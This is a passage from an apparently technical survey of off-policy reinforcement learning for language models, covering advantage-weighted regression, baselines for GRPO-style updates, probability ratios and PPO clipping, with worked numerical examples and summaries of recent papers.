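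With a replay buffer, μ is a mixture of past policies, and the baseline becomes an average of their values. Each policy counts in proportion to its share of the buffer and to how often it reached the situation. Suppose two policies supplied equal numbers of attempts. The older one reached a certain situation in 10% of its attempts and succeeded from there 20% of the time, while the newer one reached it in 30% and succeeded 60% of the time. The baseline is then

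$$\frac{0.1\times0.2+0.3\times0.6}{0.1+0.3}=0.5.$$

A single regression on the mixed data produces this average, so AWR doesn't need a separate value function for each policy. The exact solution averages the returns of all the past policies before taking the exponential, which would mean rerunning each policy from the same situation. AWR approximates this by using the one recorded return. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the weights. It also favours actions that were just lucky, which is a larger problem in long tasks.

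### What the baseline can and cannot change

Within one situation, the baseline does not change the target, because it subtracts the same constant from every return. As the previous section showed, that constant cancels when exponential weights are normalised. AWR and exponential reward-weighted regression would therefore have the same solution if the policy could represent any distribution.

Across situations, it does matter, because AWR drops the normalising constant. Up to a term that does not depend on π, its objective equals

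$$-\sum_s d_\mu(s)\,Z(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Each situation therefore counts in proportion to its frequency times its average weight, $Z(s)$. The baseline changes $Z(s)$. A network that shares its parameters across tasks will fit the tasks with large $Z$ more closely and learn them sooner, because their gradients are larger.

Suppose μ solves an easy task 80% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, with equal amounts of data for each and a reward of 1 for success. With each task's success rate as its baseline $V$, the average weights are as follows.

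| Weight | Easy task | Hard task | Easy ÷ hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R$ | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.0 |
| $\exp(R)$, β = 1 | 2.37 | 1.17 | 2.0 |
| $\exp(R-V)$, β = 1 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.0 |
| $\exp(5R)$, β = 0.2 | 118.9 | 15.7 | 7.6 |
| $\exp(5(R-V))$, β = 0.2 | 2.18 | 9.55 | 0.23 |
| $\exp(20(R-V))$, β = 0.05, limit 20 | 16.0 | 2.12 | 7.5 |

At β = 1, the baseline makes the two tasks count almost equally. At β = 0.2, the hard task counts more than four times as much as the easy one, because a success on the hard task exceeds its baseline by 0.9 and gets a weight of 90, while a success on the easy task exceeds its baseline by 0.2 and gets 2.7. In the last row, with the limit and temperature from the original experiments, every success has a weight of 20 and the easy task dominates again. So subtracting the average reward doesn't by itself balance tasks of different difficulty. Subtracting the soft value,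 β log E[exp(R/β)], would give every task an average weight of exactly 1. At β = 0.2, the soft value is 0.96 for the easy task and 0.55 for the hard one, well above the average rewards.

The limit on weights also stops the baseline from cancelling within a situation. In the four-trajectory example at β = 0.05, the target without a limit almost always succeeds, with or without a baseline. With a limit of 20, the target's success rate is 0.996 when the baseline is the average reward of 0.2, but only 0.83 without a baseline, because successes then have weight 20 and failures weight 1.

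One could restore $1/Z(s)$ by dividing the weights in each situation by their sum. *FERPO* (Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv, 2026) does this for robot control. It draws several candidate actions in each situation, scores them with a critic (a learned model of future reward), and normalises the weights. But logs from language-model agents often contain only one action per situation, because long histories rarely repeat. Normalising a single weight gives 1 whatever the reward, which would turn the method into plain imitation. With such data, the comparison between good and bad attempts comes entirely from the value function, which has to predict what other attempts would have earned.

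### Tests on simulated robots

Peng and colleagues compared AWR with reward-weighted regression on standard control tasks, averaging over five training runs. On a simulated four-legged robot, AWR scored 5,067, against 181 for reward-weighted regression. On a simulated humanoid, AWR scored 4,996 against 509, but soft actor-critic, a leading method of the time, scored 8,048. AWR and reward-weighted regression were much closer on a lunar-landing task, scoring 229 and 185.

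In experiments that removed parts of the algorithm, performance fell noticeably without the baseline or without replay. Using plain observed returns instead of smoothed estimates did less harm. Small buffers made training unstable, perhaps through overfitting, while large ones made it steadier but slower, because old data kept μ from changing and the KL limit kept the new policy close to μ. Given only a million recorded steps from another trained policy, AWR matched or beat that policy.

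These ablations are from 2019 and used networks with two small hidden layers. They also don't isolate the baseline's effect on how much weight different situations get relative to each other, because the algorithm still capped the weights. Without a baseline, more weights may have reached the cap, which would also have reduced the differences in weight between actions in the same situation.

### Whole responses as single actions

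*Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents an early version for language models, called Advantage-Leftover Lunch, or A-LoL. It treats a complete response as one action, so the value function makes only one prediction per prompt. Baheti and colleagues first fine-tuned a reference model on the data and froze it. They then trained a small value network on top of it to predict the reward that the reference model's responses would earn. They weighted each recorded response by its reward minus this prediction, with no exponential, and discarded every response for which this difference, the advantage, was negative. Of the four variants they tested, two also multiplied the weight by a clipped probability ratio, one used a KL penalty instead, and one used neither.

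The main test used conversations in which an assistant should be helpful and harmless. The method discarded about 33% of the responses that human annotators had preferred. Without a ratio or a penalty, replacing the reward with the positive advantage raised the average test reward of a 7-billion-parameter model from 54.8 to 56.4. With a single ratio for the whole response, it raised the average from 55.1 to 57.3. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 51.9, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, scored 58.6. The baseline therefore helped, though part of the gain may have come from discarding responses.

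A second experiment trained models to reply to Reddit comments, with a reward that summed five scores for qualities such as fluency and safety. The filter discarded 36% of replies from a set that users had upvoted and 48% from a set they had downvoted. After training, the two models scored almost the same, 3.15 and 3.14 out of 5, compared with 2.93 and 2.87 for the corresponding reference models without A-LoL. This suggests that a baseline can be used to find useful examples in poor data, at least as judged by the five scores that made up the reward. Neither experiment involved an agent using tools.

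### Learning to ask questions

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, 2026) used AWR to train a model to ask for missing information before answering. They took 4,680 complete requests to a commercial assistant and made them vague by removing details or the goal itself. At each point in a conversation, a stronger model that could see the missing information proposed several questions, and a simulated user answered them. The reward for each question depended on the information it obtained immediately and the average quality of the conversations that followed. The advantage was this reward minus the mean reward for all the questions proposed at that point, with the difference divided by the standard deviation of those rewards.

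This design suits AWR because every situation contains several actions to compare. When only the goal was missing, a 27-billion-parameter model asked a question in 88.4% of cases after AWR training, up from 1.6%. The overlap between its final answers and the full request, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.64. Fine-tuning on only the highest-reward conversations reached 82.0% and 0.60, so most of the gain came from the data rather than the weighting. When the request was already complete, AWR asked unnecessary questions in 5.2% of cases, slightly less often than fine-tuning at 6.4%. The simulated user cooperated fully, so the gains with real users may be smaller.

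$Z(s)$ does not depend on the model's parameters, so Zhang and colleagues drop it, but dropping it changes how much each conversation counts. Their derivation limits drift from the original model, whereas the recorded questions came from the stronger one, so in practice the target is a reweighted version of the stronger model's questions. They acknowledge that this substitution is an approximation. The trained model kept its scores on six general benchmarks, although the objective has no separate term holding it near its starting point.

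De Lima and Yang (2026), in *YIELD*, applied AWR to a related problem, using 2,281 human conversations such as court proceedings and oral-history interviews. They report that it was competitive with ordinary fine-tuning. Their value function may have limited AWR's performance because it reads the conversation after the interviewer's question, so its prediction can already include the question's benefit. Subtracting an accurate prediction of this kind would leave mainly the respondent's unpredictable behaviour. A baseline that depends on the action can shift different actions in the same situation by different amounts, and so can remove the difference between them that training needs.

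### Controlling an agent's harness

AWR can also train the software around a language model while the model itself stays frozen. *HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) trains a controller for an agent's harness, the program that runs the model and connects it to its tools. At each step, the controller chooses one of seven operations: observe, retrieve, call a tool, draft, check, revise or submit.

The data came from the original harness and exploratory versions of it. Yi and Song scored each completed attempt, subtracted that task's average score, and gave every decision in the attempt an exponential weight based on the difference. They trained on 80 tasks in each of six domains and 16 tasks from each of two adapted agent benchmarks. They tested on 20 new tasks in each of these eight settings, with nine attempts per task.

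The average score rose from 0.337 to 0.519 on τ-bench retail (a customer-service benchmark), from 0.415 to 0.547 on a database benchmark, and from 0.712 to 0.812 on coding. Scores in the other five settings changed by between −1.3 and +2.6 points. Imitating all the recorded attempts equally did worse than weighting them in every setting and lowered the coding score by 8.3 points, so the weighting made a larger difference here than in the question-asking study. Forcing a check before every submission hardly changed most scores.

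These results warrant caution. Each setting had only 20 test tasks, so a few tasks could account for much of a difference. Yi and Song also used the same scoring procedure for training and testing. The coding gain appeared under a revised scorer that gives credit for testing and checking, after the original left little room for improvement.

### Behaviours nobody meant to reward

Yi and Song did not reward checking directly, because a large enough bonus could make checking optimal even when it led to failure. The trained controller still checked its work before submitting in 113 of 1,080 episodes across the six domains, up from 1. They explain how such changes arise using an identity that holds for any non-negative weights with a positive average.

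Let $\Psi(\tau)$ be any measurable feature of a trajectory, such as its length or whether it contains a check. Weighting the data by $w$ gives the distribution $q(\tau)=\mu(\tau)w(\tau)/\mathbb{E}_\mu[w]$. The average of Ψ then changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\Psi]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[\Psi]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w\Psi]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w]}-\mathbb{E}_\mu[\Psi]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w\Psi]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[w]\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\Psi]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w]}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(w,\Psi)}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w]}.$$

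A behaviour becomes more common if it tends to occur in highly weighted attempts, whether or not it helped them succeed. In the four-trajectory example, let Ψ be 1 for well-formed tool calls and let the weight be the outcome reward. The covariance is 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.7 = −0.04. Dividing it by the average weight of 0.2 gives −0.2, so the share of well-formed calls falls from 0.7 to 0.5. A developer can make this calculation for any recorded behaviour before training.

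The baseline can change the sign of the covariance when the data contain several tasks. Suppose half the attempts are on an easy task, where the agent never checks and always earns 1. The rest are on a hard task, where half the attempts include a check and earn 0.5, and the others earn 0. Overall, 25% of attempts include a check. With weights $\exp(R)$, this share falls to 20%, because attempts on the easy task get more weight. If we first subtract each task's average reward, the share rises to 32% instead.

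The sign changes only because the baseline changes how much each task counts. Within the hard task, the share of attempts with a check rises from 50% to 62% with or without the baseline. In both cases, a policy that could learn each task separately would therefore check in 31% of attempts on an equal mix of tasks. A network that shares parameters between tasks may move closer to the pooled figures. The identity describes the weighted data exactly, but it predicts the trained policy's behavior only to the extent that the policy can reproduce those data and meets similar situations when it runs.

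The same process can favour harmful habits. In Yi and Song's research domain, the trained controller checked more often, but its rate of submitting too early rose by 25 percentage points and its average score fell slightly. Early submission may have been associated with higher weights in the training data, which would explain the increase through the identity, but the deployed rates alone cannot confirm this. The measured rate also depends heavily on the threshold for "early". None of the original harness's research episodes counted as early at the threshold Yi and Song chose, but all of them did at a higher one.

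## What the baseline does when the data are old

Advantage-weighted regression puts reward minus baseline inside an exponential, so every weight is positive and the model imitates every recorded attempt to some degree. GRPO and similar methods skip the exponential and use the difference itself as the weight. Attempts that beat the baseline become more likely, and the others become less likely. For trajectories from a behaviour policy μ, the objective is

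$$J_b(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[(R(\tau)-b)\log\pi(\tau)\big].$$

On old data, the baseline $b$ affects which policy training approaches and whether training settles at all.

### Lowering the baseline adds imitation

Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ to every weight, so

$$\nabla J_{b-\delta}(\pi)=\nabla J_b(\pi)+\delta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\big].$$

The last term is the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning on all the recorded trajectories, good and bad. Lowering the baseline therefore makes the policy imitate the behaviour policy more, and raising it pushes the policy away from everything in the data. This term is zero when π = μ, by the baseline proof in the first section, but generally not otherwise.

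KL divergence gives an equivalent description. The average of $\log\pi(\tau)$ under μ equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ minus a constant. If no reward is negative, and $\pi_R$ is the target of reward-weighted regression (μ times the reward, normalised), then

$$J_b(\pi)=-J(\mu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_R\,\|\,\pi)+b\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)+\text{constant}.$$

The first term pulls the policy towards $\pi_R$. The second pulls it towards μ when $b$ is negative and pushes it away from μ when $b$ is positive. The coefficients of the two terms have equal size when $b=J(\mu)$, the behaviour policy's mean reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* derives a version of the formula for rewards of either sign, which adds a term that pushes the policy away from the negatively rewarded trajectories.

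In the four-trajectory example, that mean is 0.2. The table shows where training ends up for each of three baselines when it starts from π = μ and each trajectory has one adjustable score.

| Baseline | Weight of A and B | Weight of C and D | Final A, B | Final C | Final D | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.17 each | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 each | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
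| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.50 each | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

All three baselines start with the same gradient and differ only as the policy moves away from μ. With a baseline of −1, imitation of μ counts five times as much as imitation of the successes, so training stops at a success rate of 0.33. With a baseline of 0, the gradient shrinks to zero as the success rate approaches 1. With a baseline of 0.2, the gradient never changes, so it keeps raising the scores of A and B and lowering those of C and D even after the policy has stopped failing. This does no harm in a table of four separate scores, but a language model uses the same parameters for all its text, so the continued updates can damage its other outputs.

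### The tipping point at the mean reward

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied this objective and worked out where it leads. If each trajectory has its own score, the gradient for that score is

$$\mu(\tau)\,(R(\tau)-b)-(J(\mu)-b)\,\pi(\tau).$$

The data fix the first part, while the second depends on the current policy. When the baseline is below the mean reward, the second part holds a trajectory back more strongly as it becomes more likely, so training settles. When the baseline equals the mean, the second part is zero. Above the mean, it changes sign and gives the largest boost to trajectories that are already likely, so the result depends on the starting policy.

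Their theorem assumes a finite set of trajectories, all of which μ sometimes produces, and exact average gradients. For a baseline below the mean, training converges to

$$\pi_b(\tau)=\frac{\max\big(0,\;\mu(\tau)(R(\tau)-b)-c\big)}{J(\mu)-b},$$

where the constant $c\ge 0$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If the baseline is below every reward, $c$ is zero and the result is the reward-weighted regression target for the reward $R-b$. As the baseline rises towards the mean, more trajectories drop out. At the mean, the only survivor is the trajectory with the largest value of $\mu(\tau)(R(\tau)-b)$, unless several tie. A and B tie in the example, which is why both remain.

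The survivor need not be the best trajectory, because this value also depends on how common the trajectory was in the data. Suppose A makes up 15% of the data and B only 5%, but B gives a fuller answer that earns 1.5. The mean reward is now 0.225. With a baseline of 0, the final policy chooses B a third of the time, and with a baseline of 0.1, 24% of the time. It stops choosing B altogether once the baseline reaches 0.167, which is still below the mean. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also shows, using a problem with three actions, that training with the mean as baseline can converge to a suboptimal policy.

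A baseline above the mean can lead to a worse outcome. In the original example with a baseline of 0.5, a policy that starts with 90% of its probability on D ends up producing only D, which always fails. D's own weight is negative, but the accelerator outweighs it.

Below the mean, the final policy is never worse than μ. To see why, solve the formula for $R(\tau)$ and average over $\pi_b$:

$$J(\pi_b)=b+(J(\mu)-b)\sum_\tau\frac{\pi_b(\tau)^2}{\mu(\tau)}+c\sum_\tau\frac{\pi_b(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}\;\ge\;J(\mu).$$

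The first sum is at least 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the last term cannot be negative. If each final policy generates the data for the next round, the policy concentrates exponentially fast on trajectories that share a single reward. That reward is the best available only when the baseline is below a threshold, which is 0.167 in the modified example. A very low baseline is safe, but it slows learning for the same reason that adding a large constant to the reward slowed reward-weighted regression.

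Arnal and colleagues illustrated this with 100 actions whose rewards they drew at random between 0 and 1. The behaviour policy's mean reward was about 0.54. After one round of training, no baseline gave an average reward above about 0.89, although the best action earned 0.999. Over 40 rounds, each with new data, baselines of 0.5 or less gave the best results. Baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 gave lower final rewards, and those at or above the mean left the policy stuck on one inferior action.

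### Language models at and below the mean

The language-model experiments used mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Arnal and colleagues trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 3 billion. They sampled eight responses per problem and set the baseline to their mean reward plus an adjustable shift. The copy of the model that generated responses received new parameters only every 250 updates. This lag is far longer than those of up to eight in earlier sections, although the learning rate was also very small.

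Training accuracy improved as the shift approached zero from below, and test accuracy showed a weaker version of the same trend. Both collapsed when the shift was zero or above, and they collapsed sooner at larger shifts. On the 8-billion-parameter model, all seven runs with no shift collapsed, while seven runs with a shift of −0.1 remained stable. The shifted method also learned faster than GRPO and reached higher accuracy, though Arnal and colleagues say this comparison needs more testing.

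They attribute the collapse to a loss of diversity, because a model that must answer many different problems can't afford to settle on a few responses. Their measurements show entropy (the variety in the model's outputs) falling faster with higher baselines, which supports this explanation. The weights suggest another mechanism that may also contribute. With the group mean as baseline, the eight weights sum to zero, so halving the probability of all eight responses leaves the objective unchanged:

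$$\sum_{i=1}^{8}(R_i-\bar R)\log\tfrac12=0.$$

In the 100-action problem, the recorded actions are the only ones, so probability cannot move outside the data. But a language model can move probability to text that appears nowhere in the data, including nonsense, and the objective does not penalize this. Lowering the baseline by δ penalizes the same halving by $\delta\log 2$ per response.

A small shift has its largest effect on hard tasks. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that, with rewards of 0 and 1, a success rate of $p$ and a downward shift of δ, successes have a total weight of $p(1-p+\delta)$ per attempt and failures $-(1-p)(p-\delta)$. Without a shift, the two totals cancel. The shift of −0.1 on the scale from −1 to 1 corresponds to δ = 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1. It reduces the negative weight on failures by 10% when the success rate is 0.5, and by half when it is 0.1. If the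 success rate is below δ, failures get a positive weight. So when all eight responses to a problem are wrong, the shift trains the model to imitate them, whereas the plain group mean would leave the model unchanged.

*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), from another group, tested a lowered baseline against GRPO on old responses to mathematics problems, with mixed results. The lowered baseline averaged 48.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. It did much better on MATH500 (79.2% against 70.2%) but worse on AMC23 (58.8% against 63.3%) and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The paper proposes a rival to both methods, so its settings may not have been the best for either.

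Even when the weights balance, the losses on good and bad responses may also fail to cancel, because each weight multiplies a log-probability under the current policy. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that in asynchronous training these log-probabilities can differ in scale between good and bad responses, and identifies the resulting imbalance as a cause of instability.

### Rewards of −1 and 0

Changing a reward from 0 and 1 to −1 and 0 has the same effect as raising the baseline from 0 to 1. Successes then have zero weight, so the model learns only from failures. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tried this in a deliberately simple setting. They trained small models on a single mathematics problem, sampled one response per round, and used the reward directly as the weight.

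With rewards of 0 and 1, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model went from solving one such problem about 10% of the time to solving it every time within about 200 rounds. Its accuracy on a full test set of other problems rose from about 2% to 40%. With rewards of −1 and 0, the Llama model and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model both failed to learn their training problem, and accuracy on the test set fell in almost every run.

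Each response came from the current model, so old data cannot explain this difference, and the average gradient is the same for both rewards. Variance is part of the difference. In the four-trajectory example, the change raises the variance of a single-sample estimate from 0.215 to 0.307. The individual updates also differ greatly. At a success rate of 10% with rewards of 0 and 1, nine rounds in ten leave the model almost unchanged and the tenth reinforces a correct response. With rewards of −1 and 0, nine rounds in ten make a wrong response less likely and shift its probability to whatever else the model tends to write. The two procedures agree only on average and for very small steps. A real run takes finite steps from single samples, so the baseline can matter a great deal even when the data are fresh.

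### When the best policy stays put

If training ever reached the best policy, would the next update leave it there? Cao and colleagues use this as a minimum requirement for learning from another policy's data. They consider updates of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[\omega(\tau)\,A(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\big],$$

where $A$ is the reward minus a baseline and $\omega$ is an optional extra weight. With one score per trajectory, the update is zero only if $\mu(\tau)\,\omega(\tau)A(\tau)$ is proportional to $\pi(\tau)$. The proof for a language model that writes one token at a time applies the same idea at every token.

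When $\omega=1$, the best policy stays where it is only if every inferior trajectory in the data has an advantage of exactly zero, because the policy never produces those trajectories itself. Their rewards must therefore equal the baseline. In the example, C and D both earn 0, so a baseline of 0 keeps the policy that splits evenly between A and B where it is, but a baseline of 0.2 does not. If the inferior trajectories have two or more different rewards, as they usually do under a composite reward, no constant baseline works.

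Cao and colleagues prove that, in general, there are only two ways to meet the requirement. One is to set $\omega$ proportional to the whole trajectory's probability ratio, $\pi(\tau)/\mu(\tau)$, at least wherever the reward differs from the baseline. This ratio is a product over all tokens, so its variance typically grows exponentially with length. If each token's ratio were 1.01, the product over 1,000 tokens would be about 21,000.

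The other way is to add a penalty for drifting from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward becomes the regularised return

$$R_\beta(\tau)=R(\tau)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)},$$

and the baseline must equal the optimal soft value. The best policy under this penalty is the exponential target from earlier sections, $\pi^*(\tau)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\exp(R(\tau)/\beta)/Z$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

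$$R(\tau)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}=\beta\log Z.$$

The right-hand side is the soft value, which is the same for every trajectory. At the best policy, all trajectories therefore have the same regularised return, and the mean of any group equals the soft value regardless of which policy produced the group. Every advantage is then zero and the update stops. Computing the advantages requires neither $Z$ nor the probabilities under μ.

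In the example with $\pi_{\text{ref}}=\mu$ and β = 1, the soft value is 0.295. A success has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.705, because the best policy makes it about twice as likely as the reference does. A failure has a reward of 0 and a bonus of 0.295, because the best policy makes it less likely. Both regularised returns are therefore 0.295, and the baseline must be their mean rather than the mean reward of 0.2. With a baseline of 0.2, every trajectory would have an advantage of 0.095 and, by the identity above, the update would just imitate μ.

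GRPO differs from this update in its use of probability ratios, its division by the standard deviation, and how it includes the KL term. The result therefore supports a method similar to GRPO but does not cover GRPO as developers usually run it.

### Why random environments break the result

The cancellation requires each action to determine what happens next, which is true when the model generates plain text but often not when it calls tools. The policy can change how often it makes a query but not how often the query succeeds, so its probabilities can't offset random variation in the results as the formula requires.

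Suppose a database replies half the time and times out otherwise. The best policy can expect a regularised return of 0.7 after a reply and 0.1 after a timeout, for an average of 0.4. Even at the best policy, trajectories with a reply then have an average advantage of +0.3, and those with a timeout have −0.3. This offset acts like a wrong baseline for the actions that follow. The update moves the policy toward the behaviour policy's actions after a reply and away from them after a timeout, whether or not those actions were good. The errors vanish only if the behaviour policy already acts optimally in those situations.

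Cao and colleagues state that the best policy is generally not a stationary point in random environments. This makes the theorem less useful for tool-using agents, unless their environments are close to deterministic, as a code sandbox with fixed tests may be.

### A lower baseline as caution

Researchers who study learning from fixed logs usually recommend pessimism, meaning caution about behaviour that the logs cover poorly. Without it, training may favour actions that look good only because the data contain too little evidence against them. Cao and colleagues show that lowering the baseline by a constant produces this caution when the objective includes the KL term.

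The same arithmetic that explains the collapse in language models shows why a lower baseline is needed. If we start from the best policy and move half the probability of every recorded trajectory to an unrecorded one, each recorded trajectory's regularised return rises by $\beta\log 2$. The group mean rises by the same amount, so every advantage remains zero and the update does not reverse the shift. A lower baseline adds imitation of the data, which moves probability back to the recorded trajectories.

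Cao and colleagues also describe the shifted update as a game. The policy tries to score well while an opponent picks the worst reward function for the policy among those that fit the data reasonably well. The opponent is constrained on recorded trajectories but has much more freedom to assign low rewards to unrecorded ones, which makes those unattractive to the policy.

The benefit appears in how much the data must cover. A standard measure for a policy π is

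$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\sum_\tau\frac{\pi(\tau)^2}{\mu(\tau)}-1,$$

which is large when π often does things that are rare in the data. In the example, it is 4 for the policy that splits evenly between A and B and 9 for the policy that always chooses A. It is infinite for a policy that ever does something μ never does.

Without a shift, the guarantee requires this measure to be bounded for every policy the model could represent. The shortfall from the best policy is then at most of the order of $\sqrt{(1+C)/n}$, where $C$ is the bound and $n$ is the number of tasks. A language model can represent policies that write almost anything, so no realistic log meets this condition. With a shift, the trained policy does nearly as well as any comparison policy that the data cover, with a shortfall of at most the order of $(\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)+k)/\sqrt n$. The term $k$ depends on the length of the task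 and the variety of policies the model can represent. To compete with the even split between A and B, for instance, the logs need only contain enough of A and B. (For tasks with several steps, the theorems sum the measure over the steps.)

Both theorems assume a deterministic environment, training that finds the exact minimum, and a limit on how far any allowed policy can differ from the reference. The second also requires the set of policies to be closed under a certain kind of averaging. Both theorems apply to an objective with a KL term, which Arnal and colleagues left out of their experiments, so they don't directly explain the stable runs at −0.1.

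The shifts also differ in size. In the theorem, the shift shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ and is about 0.004 for 10,000 tasks with eight attempts each. The experimental shift was equivalent to 0.05 on a 0–1 scale. The theorem ignores constant factors, so 0.004 isn't a practical recommendation, but the theorem suggests that developers should reduce the shift as they collect more data.

### Is the mean reward the best baseline?

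Developers often treat the mean reward as the default. On fresh data, it is a reasonable choice for reducing noise, though the first section found a better constant (0.42) for the example. There is also an argument for it that doesn't depend on fresh data. Yao and colleagues compare every pair of responses in a group, raising the better one and lowering the worse one in proportion to the difference in reward. For response $i$ in a group of $K$, these adjustments add up to

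$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}(R_i-R_j)=K(R_i-\bar R),$$

which is the group-mean advantage multiplied by $K$. Their full derivation takes one gradient step on a regression loss of the kind that a later section covers. It makes no assumption about which policy wrote the responses, but it also doesn't show that repeated steps on the same data lead to a good policy, and they say so.

The experiments do not show that the mean is the best baseline either. When Hu, Xie and colleagues replaced rewards of 0 and 1 with GRPO's advantage in their one-problem setting, accuracy on other problems did not improve and training became less stable. The advantage did help on problems that the model initially solved less than 5% of the time, where it prevented some of the sharp drops in test accuracy. In the long runs by Arnal and colleagues, a baseline slightly below the mean worked better than the mean.

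*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, however, found the best results with a baseline above the mean reward. With rewards of −1 and 1, using the mean as the baseline gives successes and failures equal total weight. Accuracy peaked when successes had about 10–20% of the total weight, which requires a higher baseline. The method reduces a failure's weight as the model becomes less likely to repeat it, so failures cannot keep changing the model indefinitely. The best baseline therefore depends on what else in the objective limits the effect of negative weights.

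A single baseline for all tasks is too low for easy tasks and too high for hard ones. Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of attempts at a task with a success rate of 0.8 and one with a rate of 0.1. The batch mean is 0.45, which is 0.35 below the easy task's mean and 0.35 above the hard task's. On old data, using the batch mean as the baseline therefore adds to the update a term that trains the model to imitate every recorded attempt at the easy task and one that pushes it away from every recorded attempt at the hard task.

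This may help explain a collapse reported in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. Plain REINFORCE, with rewards of −1 and 1 and no baseline (equivalent to a baseline of zero), at first improved on mathematics problems but later produced mostly invalid answers. About a third of the recorded answers were wrong, so the overall mean reward was above zero. But on every problem that the original model solved less than half the time, the mean reward was below zero, and so below the baseline. Arnal and colleagues subtract each problem's own mean reward for this reason. However, *FlashREINFORCE* avoided collapse with a batch mean as its baseline, possibly because of its KL filter.

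## Probability ratios and learning from failures

Lowering the baseline limits the effect of negative weights by adding imitation of the old data. Another remedy is to multiply each weight by the trajectory's probability ratio, $\pi(\tau)/\mu(\tau)$, so that failures lose influence as the model stops producing them. The exact ratio varies too much for long trajectories, so developers cap it, clip it, or apply it only to failures.

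### Why a negative weight has no floor

A recorded failure with a weight of −1 adds $-\log\pi(\tau)$ to the objective. Making that failure ten times less likely raises this term by about 2.3, whether its probability falls from 0.1 to 0.01 or from one in a billion to one in ten billion. The term has no upper bound, so training can keep lowering the log-probability indefinitely.

Fresh sampling prevents this because the policy trains on a failure less often as it produces that failure less often. Suppose a trajectory has its own score and a small probability. On fixed data, each update lowers the score by about the same amount, so the probability shrinks exponentially. On fresh data, the average update is proportional to the probability, so the updates get smaller as the probability falls. If the probability halves in the first ten updates in both cases, then after 100 updates it will have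 fallen about 1,000-fold on fixed data and about 11-fold on fresh data.

Such endless updates do no harm in the four-trajectory example but can damage a language model's other outputs, as the previous section explained. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Nicolas Le Roux, Marc Bellemare and colleagues warn that without safeguards the updates eventually cause degenerate behaviour.

### The exact correction and its cost

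Importance sampling multiplies each old trajectory by this ratio, which restores the gradient of the expected reward:

$$\nabla J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\Big].$$

The baseline then affects only the noise, as it does on fresh data. A failure's ratio also approaches zero as its probability does, which restores the limit that fresh sampling provides.

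As with KL divergence, only the model's own tokens enter the calculation. *InterQ-RL* (2026) requires both policies to have faced the same tasks, environment and rules of interaction for this to hold. Logs recorded with an older version of a tool may not meet this condition. The behaviour policy must also have given some probability to every action the current policy might take.

A trajectory's ratio is the product of its token ratios, which makes it impractical for long trajectories. Over 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.01 per token compounds to about 21,000, while 0.99 per token compounds to about 0.00004. Two trajectories whose token ratios differ by only 2% can therefore have weights that differ by a factor of almost 500 million, and a few trajectories will dominate any realistic batch.

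The exact ratio also slows learning from successes. If the current policy gives a recorded success a hundredth of the probability it had when it was recorded, the ratio cuts that success's weight to 0.01, even though the model most needs to learn this behaviour.

### Truncation and clipping

Truncated importance sampling replaces the ratio with $\min(\pi(\tau)/\mu(\tau),\,1)$. It never removes an update completely, but no trajectory gets more than its original weight. The cap introduces a bias, so the baseline again affects the direction of training. Le Roux and colleagues show that a positive baseline then favours trajectories above the cap, which makes the policy more deterministic, while a negative baseline restrains them.

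PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm from 2017, removes some updates altogether. With ratio $r$, advantage $A$ and a small constant ε, often 0.2, it maximises

$$\min\big(rA,\;\mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" moves any value outside the range to the nearest limit. Two kinds of update disappear:

- If the advantage is positive and the ratio is already above $1+\varepsilon$, the gradient is zero.
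- If the advantage is negative and the ratio is already below $1-\varepsilon$, the gradient is zero.

PPO keeps the updates that would bring the policy back towards μ and weights them by their full ratio, so a failure that has become five times as likely as it was under μ gets five times the weight. GRPO applies the same rule to each token, and all tokens in a response share one advantage. When a response fails, clipping stops PPO from lowering a token's probability further once it has fallen 20%. But as the data get older, more tokens leave the permitted range and the model learns less from the data.

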